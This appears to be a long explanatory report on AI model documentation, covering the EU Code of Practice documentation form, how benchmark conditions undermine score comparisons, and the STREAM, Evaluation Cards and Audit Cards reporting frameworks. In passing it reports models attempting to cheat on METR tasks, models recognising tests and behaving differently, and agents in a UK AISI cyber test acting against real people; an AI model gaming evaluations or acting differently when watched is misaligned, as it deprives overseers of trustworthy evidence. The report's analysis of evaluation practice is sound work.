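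"Unasked" seems to mean "without having to give reasons". Under the chapter, signatories are also to publish contact details for downstream providers to request the information, and OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers who want the EU documentation to a contact form. An engineer comparing two suppliers may therefore have to write to both, and the answer to a follow-up question can take another 14 days.

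The public has no right to see any of the completed form. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing it in whole or in part. The Act does require providers to publish a summary of their training content, which has a separate template.

### Some fields filled in for Apertus

Apertus, a language model from Swiss public universities, is a convenient example because its makers publish nearly everything about it. The entries below are illustrative and come from the project's public documents, not from a form its makers completed. The main sources are the model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, and the technical report, *Apertus*, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025). The release date and two of the channels come from Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that offers the model to business customers.

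| Field | Entry for Apertus 70B | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Apertus-70B-2509, in a collection with an 8B model and "Instruct" versions of both | All three |
| Release date | 2 September 2025 | All three |
| Architecture | Decoder-only transformer with 80 layers | All three |
| Input | Text, up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) | All three for the type; AI Office and downstream providers for the limit |
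| Size, as a range | 50 to 100 billion parameters | National authorities, downstream providers |
| Channels for downstream use | Hugging Face (full access to the weights); Swisscom's platform; the Public AI Inference Utility | Downstream providers |
| Other assets | Scripts that rebuild the training data, intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation suites | AI Office, downstream providers |
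| Source of data | Publicly available datasets | All three |
| Training data, exact | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | AI Office |
| Training compute, exact | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (estimate) | AI Office |

The last figure comes from a common rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

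6 × (7.0 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴.

Even with such open developers, some boxes are hard to fill in. National authorities get the number of tokens to at least one significant figure, and a provider that rounded to one would report 15 trillion as 20 trillion. Training time is harder still. The model's standing instructions, which LM Studio reproduces on its page for Apertus, describe training on 4,096 chips "over 3 months". The form has one box for one to three months and another for three to six, so the answer depends on whether "over" means "during" or "more than". The AI Office would not face this ambiguity, because it would receive the number of days.

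The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) used the EU's public template for training content to cover four versions of Apertus 1.5 in one document, dated July 2026, and entered "N/A" for models they build on. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) assessed an earlier summary, for the 2025 model, and gave it 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest marks of any summary assessed by then. The data sources scored 100 for clarity, but the general information, the easiest part to fill in, scored only about 48. The assessors also noted superfluous text in some fields, which is easy to avoid by answering only what each field asks.

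### Three entries, judged for comparability

A tick for data sources does well on the first two steps of comparability, because every provider chooses from the same six categories and the form refers them all to the Commission's definitions. It fails on the third step because the categories are so broad that a difference, or the lack of one, means little. Apertus and Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, both used publicly available datasets, but their free-text answers in the public template differ. Apertus's makers name their main multilingual source, FineWeb-2, and describe how they removed the pages of site owners who had opted out of AI crawling, applying the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls too. Mistral AI (2026) writes that its datasets "include Common Crawl", a large public archive of web pages, and describes the rest by genre.

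The ticks can also exaggerate differences between developers. FineWeb-2 consists of web pages that someone else had already crawled. A developer that crawled the same pages itself would tick "web crawling" and look like a different sort of company from one that used FineWeb-2.

Training compute is the most precise of the three, but differences in how providers count it can have legal consequences. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for Apertus is below that threshold, but a method that gave a figure 60% higher would put it above. One provider might count only the main training run while another adds fine-tuning and the long-context stage, so two forms could show different figures for similar amounts of work. The entry therefore passes the first step but only partly passes the second,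 and a reader has to check the method field before drawing conclusions from the number.

The rounded figure for national authorities is even less reliable, because the form gives 10²⁴ as an example of an order of magnitude without saying how to round. For Apertus, a provider would enter 10²⁴ if it rounded down to a power of ten, but 10²⁵, which is the threshold, if it rounded to the nearest one.

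The entry for intended uses is flawed because a provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. If one supplier lists translation and customer support and another forbids medical diagnosis, readers can't tell whether the first also forbids diagnosis or whether the second recommends translation, though both have filled in the field correctly. The field for types of system has the same flaw, since the provider can list either suitable or unsuitable systems. Requiring both lists would fix the problem and add perhaps 200 words to the form. The drafters presumably wanted to spare providers of open models, who can't easily limit what people do with them, but the form already lets such providers enter "N/A" when their licence rules out a list of uses.

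### What the form leaves out

The form has no field for the model's performance, known limitations, or safety test results. A downstream provider can learn from it that the larger Apertus model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters, but size is a poor guide to performance on the six general-language tests in the public card. The 70B model averages 67.5% on those tests and the 8B model 65.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is in a higher size range than the 8B model, averages 58.1%.

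This gap is surprising because Article 53 lists "the results of its evaluation" among the things the documentation covers, and the documentation is meant to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's limitations. Under the chapter, downstream providers can request more information where they need it for that understanding. Trade secrets limit this right, and the model provider decides what form the answer takes, so two model providers answering the same request can send unrelated sets of test results. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act, so a provider that fills in every field would be wise to keep its test results ready.

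The March draft did include some of this in its last part, which applied only to models with systemic risk. That part had fields for the evaluation strategy and results, adversarial testing, changes made through alignment and fine-tuning, and the architecture of the system around the model. Providers could skip most of these fields if the information was already in their Safety and Security Model Report. The final form dropped the whole part, and the Transparency chapter points instead to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, under which providers keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures in case the AI Office requests them.

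The Model Report works differently from a form. The provider writes it before releasing the model and sends it to the AI Office without waiting for a request. It must cover four named risks (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and any others the provider has identified. The provider must describe the model and its expected uses, then justify its view that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold and explain how it decided to go ahead.

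Evidence has to accompany the argument. The provider reports its risk analysis, its safety measures and its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the headline figure matches what the model did. It also includes the findings of independent outside evaluators or explains why there were none. An invented passage shows the kind of reasoning involved:

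> In our tests, the model found flaws in small programs but never completed an attack on a company network without help. We therefore consider the added risk acceptable with our current safeguards. That judgment would no longer hold if outside testers completed such an attack using tools we did not try, or if someone obtained the model without its safeguards.

That paragraph could not be reduced to a tick box. Its value lies in the last sentence, from which the AI Office can learn what to look out for after release. But such a passage would be hard to compare with a competitor's, since each company chooses its own tests and sets its own level of acceptable risk. In effect, the drafters have separated the comparable facts from the important ones by putting them in different documents.

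That division makes some sense for the AI Office, which can read both documents. It works less well for downstream providers, who have no right to the Model Report, although signatories publish a summary of it where that helps to reduce systemic risk. It doesn't help with models below the systemic-risk level, which need no Model Report. For those models, the form would benefit from a short field for known limitations and a few test results, with the method used for each.

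### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of Qwen and Kimi, are not on the Commission's list either.

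Article 53 applies to Meta and xAI as much as to OpenAI, whether or not a company signs the Code. The Code itself creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission that its own method is adequate, and it can't rely on the lighter paperwork that the Commission promises signatories. It also doesn't have to answer the common list of questions, so Meta may document its training compute in a different unit or at a different precision and still comply.

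### Is the form worth filling in?

The best argument for the form is that it gets companies to answer the same routine but necessary questions, when they would otherwise pick their own. These include which version the model is, which other models it came from, what hardware it needs, and under what licence a customer can use it. Frontier model cards can answer these questions poorly even at several hundred pages. The form also takes little work, since most of its entries are facts that a developer's staff already know, and 3,000 words is not much for a company that has just written a system card.

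The form also makes clear that the signatory must update the documentation when something relevant changes and keep each old version until ten years after the model reached the market. This would let an official establish what the company recorded at launch, even if the public card has since changed. Signatories also have a deadline for answering downstream questions, something else the usual model card lacks.

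Public disclosure under a related EU template suggests that a required field can get some information from a reluctant company. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored Mistral 0 for explaining how it acquires its data and quoted a statement that the company does not communicate about its training datasets. In its later EU summary for Ministral 3 8B, Mistral named Common Crawl and listed the general types of its other public datasets. This information is still vague, and the two documents may not concern the same model, but Mistral did answer a question it had previously declined to discuss.

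The main objection to the form is that few people can see the completed version. Only the AI Office could ever compare complete forms from different providers. Downstream providers can compare their half of the entries, which is enough to tell whether a model will run on their equipment and whether its licence suits them, but not which model makes fewer mistakes. Researchers and journalists see nothing unless a provider volunteers it, so outside experts can't check a confidential form. In a public model card, a vague entry like "general limitations of foundation models" would at least draw criticism.

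Energy use shows the limits of fixed fields, even for the AI Office. The Decoder reported that Mistral admitted its own study of a model's environmental footprint was a rough estimate, because no established standard exists for such studies. A figure in megawatt-hours with two significant figures looks exact, but the AI Office may receive figures that differ mainly because one company included cooling and another did not.

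On balance, the form seems worth having as a minimum. Readers can use it to compare models' identity, size, licence and technical fit, but not to tell which model is safer.

### Enforcement and experience so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) GPAI obligations*, by the guidance firm Sorena, gives a later deadline of 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

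The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, finds their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation already, whether under the Code or in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel where downstream providers can report problems, which may become the quickest way to find out whether the 14-day promise works.

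The Commission has also hardened its public language. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman told reporters the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A badly completed form is unlikely to lead to a recall. But the form is among the first things an official investigating a model would request, and a provider that has not already completed it will have to do so under a deadline.

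The form appears unchanged since July 2025, and the Commission has so far focused on explaining other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and offers a checklist for assigning them. Providers describe this allocation in a company-wide safety framework, so it doesn't have to be copied into every model's documentation.

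Little has been published yet about experience with completed forms, which is unsurprising because providers may keep them confidential. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised European standard is published, and that standard could keep the form's fields, change them or replace the form entirely.

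## Writing test results so that two developers' numbers can be compared

The EU form has no field for test results, and NIST's draft doesn't require any, so a buyer comparing two models has to rely on the scores in the developers' cards. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two cards can report the same benchmark under the same heading even though the developers ran different tests.

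Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, explain how they made the Free Systems trading cards from 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in all. They found that the releases shared few head-to-head results. Even when two developers reported the same benchmark, they could differ in the subset of tasks, the reasoning effort or the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

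### What can differ under one heading

| Condition | How it changes the score | What a template can require |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | A reworded or revised test may be harder than the original | Name, version and any changes the developer made |
| Task subset | The chosen tasks may be easier than the rest | Number of tasks run, number in the full test, method of choosing |
| Tools | Web search can turn a test of knowledge into a test of looking things up | List of tools and scaffolding |
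| Reasoning effort | More thinking usually raises the score and the cost | Name of the setting, limit on time or length |
| Attempts | Counting the best of several attempts raises the score | Number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
| Sample size | A small test leaves more room for chance | Number of tasks and runs, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Grading | A lenient grader gives more points for the same answers | Who or what graded, with which instructions, and any check by experts |
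| Safeguards | A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer | Which safeguards were on, and the score without them |

If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. One model card could report 30% and another 83% for the same model on the same task, if the first counts one attempt and the second counts five.

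Grading can change a result even more. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded the affected data, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three robust, but a developer could report any of them in a field headed "time horizon".

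Developers and academics often leave out test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

A template can require developers to disclose all eight conditions, but requiring everyone to use the same settings is riskier. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Optimal stopping* (2026) that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. A low common limit would therefore give misleading results, even though the conditions were equal. A template could instead include two scores, one at a common budget for comparison and one at the developer's best settings to show how far the model can go.

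### STREAM, item by item

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

It has 28 items in six groups. For each item, a report earns half a point if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it also gives all or most of the extra detail.

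| Item | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| 1. Purpose | Ability measured, and the threat it bears on | Why the test suits that ability, and its main limits |
| 2. What a score could show | Whether it is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Score ranges, reasons for them, whether set beforehand |
| 3. Sample question | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical |
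| **Construction and grading** | | |
| 4. Number of questions | Number used | Size of the full test, how the subset was chosen |
| 5. Format and scoring | Form of the answers | Unusual scoring, departures from the designers' method |
| 6. Answer key | Who wrote it | Quality checks |
| 7. Human graders | Qualifications, affiliation | Number, recruitment |
| 8. Human grading | Instructions, whether blinded | Graders per answer, how they settled disagreements |
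| 9. Agreement among graders | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| 10. Automated grader | Underlying model | Changes made to it |
| 11. Automated grading | Instructions, basis of judgement | Sample prompt, gradings per answer |
| 12. Check on the automated grader | Whether anyone checked it | Level of agreement, share of the test checked |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| 13. Model version | Versions tested, and whether any was the released one | Estimated difference from the released model |
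| 14. Safeguards | Those active, and any attempts to get round them | How hard the testers tried |
| 15. Methods | Prompts, tools, sampling and scaffolding | Detailed settings and resource limits |
| **Model performance** | | |
| 16. Score | A suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum | Exact figure, reason for the choice |
| 17. Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
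| 18. Other conditions | Results under them, or a statement that there are none | Figures, or the reason for having none |
| **Comparison** | | |
| 19. Human participants | Number, qualifications | Recruitment, likely bias |
| 20. Human scores | Summary figure | Uncertainty, differences from the model's test |
| 21. Human conditions | Time and resources allowed | Incentives, time spent |
| 22. No human comparison | Reason | Supporting detail |
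| 23. Substitute comparison | Another reference point | Why it is valid, main uncertainties |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| 24. Conclusion | Ability, risk and effect on decisions | Weight of each test, other evidence |
| 25. What would have changed it | The results that would have done so | Whether registered beforehand |
| 26. Forecast | Likely gains over three to six months | Reasons, when a threshold may be reached |
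| 27. Time for review | Some indication | Rough figure |
| 28. Disagreements | Whether there were any | What they were, how the developer handled them |

Items 7 to 9 apply when people grade the answers, and items 10 to 12 apply when a model does. Developers complete items 19 to 21 if their report includes human scores, and items 22 and 23 if it doesn't.

All this information must be in the report itself, so Google's practice of sending readers to an earlier card would lose marks. A developer may leave out hazardous details without penalty if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body.

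McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example entry for each item. In the entry for item 2, a fictional developer states before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has the skill and would call for more tests. The entry for item 18 is a table in which the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also raise its resource limits and take the best of five attempts.

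The accompanying form takes three pages and consists mostly of sentences with gaps. The developer completes the first part once, with the threats, model versions, usual elicitation methods and conclusions. It then repeats the second part for each test. An invented entry, shortened from what the form requires, might read:

> We used all 240 of the test's multiple-choice questions. We tested the released model with its safeguards off, web search on and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. It scored 61% on average over ten runs (95% confidence interval 55% to 67%). Fifteen virologists scored 52% on the same questions, with eight hours and internet access but no AI.

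An engineer could compare this with a competitor's entry in a few minutes, mostly using items 4, 5 and 13 to 17, plus the grading items when answers are open-ended. A template writer who only wants comparable scores could start with these. Items 24 to 28 are for judging the developer's reasoning.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws. Some requirements apply only "where applicable". McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to spot a breach, so a developer that changes a benchmark's scoring without mentioning it may look fully compliant.

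### Three model reports checked against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM in October 2025 to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment for Gemini. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

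The 28 items count as 23 because some are alternatives. Of these, 16 were met at least partly for at least one test in some report, and eight of those were met in full. Entries for individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's entry for ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, and its entry for a set of long-form questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best entry met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

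Developers sometimes left out different information about the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio designed to measure skill in solving problems with laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its entry by reporting both.

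None of the three met the other seven items, which included a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Developers may fear that sample questions would help attackers or end up in training data, and may consider their elicitation methods commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues respond that one redacted question reveals little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also asks for one sample question per benchmark in its proposal *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

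Without human expert scores, Google's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro and earlier Gemini models showed steady improvement but not whether the level of performance was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was still imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

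Model cards have grown much longer since spring 2025, so these counts may no longer describe them. STREAM still appears to be at version 1, and no frontier developer seems to have announced adopting it. McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to extend easily to cybersecurity and to AI that improves itself, but they offered only preliminary advice for studies that compare people working with and without AI.

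NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes an effort to make biological test results comparable across organisations and countries. The group distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system, its safeguards, and how much AI changes what people can do, because each supports a different conclusion. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how often those safeguards block harmless requests.

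### Evaluation Cards: what the public record contains

Lists like STREAM depend on developers filling them in. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built a website that gathers published results and flags what is missing from them. (A proposal with a similar name, *EvalCards* (2025), is a separate project.)

The site files each score under five levels. Reuel and colleagues show how the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH breaks down:

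| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related tests of the same ability | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several tests together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With the full path, a reader can tell this score from one on a different set of MATH questions. The site also matches up different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then attaches four signals:

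- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the settings needed to run the test again. The minimum is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need the testing software, the plan and the limits.
- Completeness: how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark covers.
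- Comparability: whether scores for the same model on the same test differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between reporters.

By mid-2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only 3.5% of these combinations had all the settings in the minimum list, and none of the agent tests had a recorded plan and limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records included 16.6% of them on average.

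The 3.5% may understate how much developers report. The site takes its results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions deep in a long system card. But the minimum is also lenient, because it leaves out reasoning effort. Either way, someone with only the collected record could rerun very few of these tests faithfully.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to check it against. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

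That threshold takes no account of the size of the test. Suppose two organisations each run the same model on 200 questions and it gets about 80% right. The standard error of the difference between their scores could be as high as 4 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points would be flagged even though it might be due to chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be at most 0.8 points. A gap of 3 points would then almost certainly be real, but it would not be flagged.

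### Audit Cards: who ran the test, and with what access

Even a complete set of test settings leaves out whether the testers were independent and how much time they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording six features of each evaluation: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All of this can go in a section of an existing card.

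Two invented entries show why access belongs beside a score:

> Tester A: We found no dangerous ability. We had three days with the public version, which refused 40% of our questions.

> Tester B: We found no dangerous ability. We had six weeks with a version that had no safeguards, and the developer paid us a fixed fee regardless of the result.

Both entries have the same finding, but B's evidence is much stronger. Without the second sentence in each entry, a buyer would treat the two results as equal.

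Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each feature. The averages were 1.25 for what was tested and 1.15 for how it was tested, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how testers were selected and paid. Seven reports stated what resources the testers had. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details tended to be about people recruited for human comparisons. None said when its findings would expire, for example after further training of the model.

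The scoring is coarse and measures openness, so a report would earn full marks for outside review by stating that there was none and explaining why. Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended that reports disclose the testers' access.

### One virology test in three reports

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example for a comparison because three developers reported results on it within a few months and SecureBio later retested two OpenAI models. The table lists the conditions that Reed and colleagues identified.

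| Condition | OpenAI, o3 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Answers | Choose one | Choose one | Choose all that are correct |
| Question set | Early version | Early version | Final version, it seems |
| Confidence interval | No | Yes | No |
| Human expert scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |

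Readers can use the table to judge whether the scores are comparable before looking at them. Anthropic's score can't be compared with the other two, because choosing every correct answer is much harder than choosing one. The o3 and Gemini scores don't have that problem, but any gap between them might come from the prompts, tools or number of attempts, which neither developer described fully.

The answer format also affected a comparison between two models from one company. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer. When SecureBio tested both in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format had reached a ceiling, so it could no longer separate the two models.

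Sample size determines how much weight the 9-point gap can bear. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

On a test of 300 questions, a convenient round number, that gives

o3: √(0.44 × 0.56 / 300) ≈ 0.029

o1: √(0.35 × 0.65 / 300) ≈ 0.028

difference: √(0.029² + 0.028²) ≈ 0.040.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which puts the 9-point gap between about 1 and 17 points. o3 is probably better at this kind of question, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. A gap of this size needs about 225 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so if a card gives both percentages but not the number of questions, readers can't tell whether the models differ.

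The same formula gives an uncertainty of about 8 points either way for the difference between two scores of 59% on 300 questions. The tie is therefore compatible with o3 being 8 points better, so "no difference found" would have been more accurate than "no difference".

The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, which usually overstates the uncertainty when both models took the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. If developers published results for each question, readers could compare the models more precisely, although for a dangerous subject developers might have to identify the questions by number and withhold the text.

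Repeated runs can make the standard error look too small. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a score of 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, averaged over 25 trials. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for 500 tasks, but counting 25 × 500 = 12,500 separate answers would reduce it to 0.35 points. Repeating the tasks shows how much the model varies from run to run, but it adds no new tasks, so it provides little information about how the model would do on others of the same kind.

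STREAM's model entry for item 17 doesn't make clear what its confidence interval covers. It reports a score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The scores in the entry for item 16 vary by 8.2 points from run to run, and 8.2 / √10 × 1.96 gives a half-width of about 5 points, close to the reported one. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs. Another model entry describes a test of 48 questions. On a test of that size, the formula for uncertainty from the choice of questions would give a half-width of up to 14 points. Both figures can be right, because the first estimates variation when the same questions are asked again and the second estimates variation across sets of similar questions. A template should require developers to state which kind of variation their interval covers, because otherwise confidence intervals will be as hard to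 compare as scores.

### What a form cannot fix

The virology comparison was possible only because the developers used related tests, and developers often don't. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer's cybersecurity tests. Two were public benchmarks, CyberGym and Cybench. The others included 23 private challenges developed with the company Irregular, and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers developed with Carnegie Mellon University. As with xAI's refusal test, competitors can't run the private tests, however well the developer documents them.

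Developers often have good reasons to use private tests. Campsie and colleagues note that frontier models now score near the top of several familiar benchmarks, and developers write new tests for abilities and risks that the old ones miss. If a template required only the old benchmarks, readers could compare the numbers, but the numbers would no longer distinguish the models. A template could require a few shared tests and let developers add their own, but someone would have to replace the shared tests as models improved, and scores on the new tests would not be comparable with earlier scores.

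Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Campsie and colleagues point out that Anthropic has reported this in its own models and acknowledged that it lowers confidence in the results. A template can require developers to report how often a model wrote that it suspected a test, but a model may notice without writing it down. If two models give harmful answers equally rarely but one recognises the test more often, nobody knows how to correct the scores for this difference.

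Safety scores are especially prone to both problems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The two models might rank in the opposite order on a different set.

The main alternative to better forms is for one outside body to run the same tests on every developer's model, with the same settings and grader. That would settle most of the eight conditions, and a private test would be harder for developers to train for. Parts of such a system exist. SecureBio tests models for biological risk before release and has published its own reports on some of them. With other testers in the AI Evaluator Forum, it has adopted a common standard, AEF-1. In July 2026, a network of government institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the US, the EU and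 Japan, met in Seoul as it completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces that guidance.

Common testing would also have weaknesses. Developers grant access voluntarily and can refuse or limit it. According to UK AISI, some frontier tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens. Few outsiders can afford that for every release. Relying on one tester would also leave every developer without results if that tester had to stop. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. A model that recognises a developer's test may also recognise an official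 one.

Outside testers also omit information. Their records in Evaluation Cards lacked most of the basic settings, and the METR and UK AISI reports that Staufer and colleagues scored got zero for disclosing selection and payment. Giving evaluators access is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) adds that, whoever ran the test, readers can learn little from an agent's final score about which approaches it tried or how the test's set-up shaped its work.

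Common testing is worth the effort for a few abilities where a wrong comparison could be dangerous, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For everything else, developers will keep testing their own models, and an easier improvement is a form that lists the settings, the number of questions and the uncertainty. Outside testers should fill in the same form, because a reader comparing a developer's 61% with a tester's 52% needs to know the conditions for both.

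## Arranging the document in layers for different readers

An engineer comparing two test scores needs the form to list every test condition, but most people open a system card for other reasons. A fund manager deciding whether to buy a developer's shares doesn't need to know the answer format of a virology test, and a journalist on launch morning doesn't have time to look it up. A template can serve these readers by presenting the same material at several levels of detail, but its writer first has to know who they are and what they decide.

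### Who reads and what they decide

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, name four groups of readers. Investors want to know how AI affects a company's finances, governments want to know how it affects society and the economy, civil-society organisations look for harm to people, and AI researchers look for information that helps them make models safer. Both writers have spent decades on sustainability reporting and have ties to Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations. They therefore have some stake in the answer, but their list is a reasonable start. The table adds customers and journalists.

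| Reader | Decision | What they need first | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a downstream provider | Which of two models to build on | Scores on similar tasks with their conditions, known limitations, licence | Model |
| Safety researcher | Whether a safety claim holds, and what to test next | Methods, sample outputs, tests that went badly | Model and system |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, restrict a model or change a rule | The risks the developer found, and its reasons for accepting them | System and company |
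| Investor | Whether to hold the shares | The largest risks to the business, and who on the board answers for them | Company |
| Civil-society group | Which practices to oppose | Who might come to harm, and how the company would respond | System |
| Journalist | What to report today | The biggest change since the last release, and the main doubt about it | Any of the three |

Accountants treat information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. A documentation team can apply this test to each sentence of a summary by asking which reader would decide differently without it. Much of what companies like to report, such as descriptions of their programmes and practices, would probably fail.

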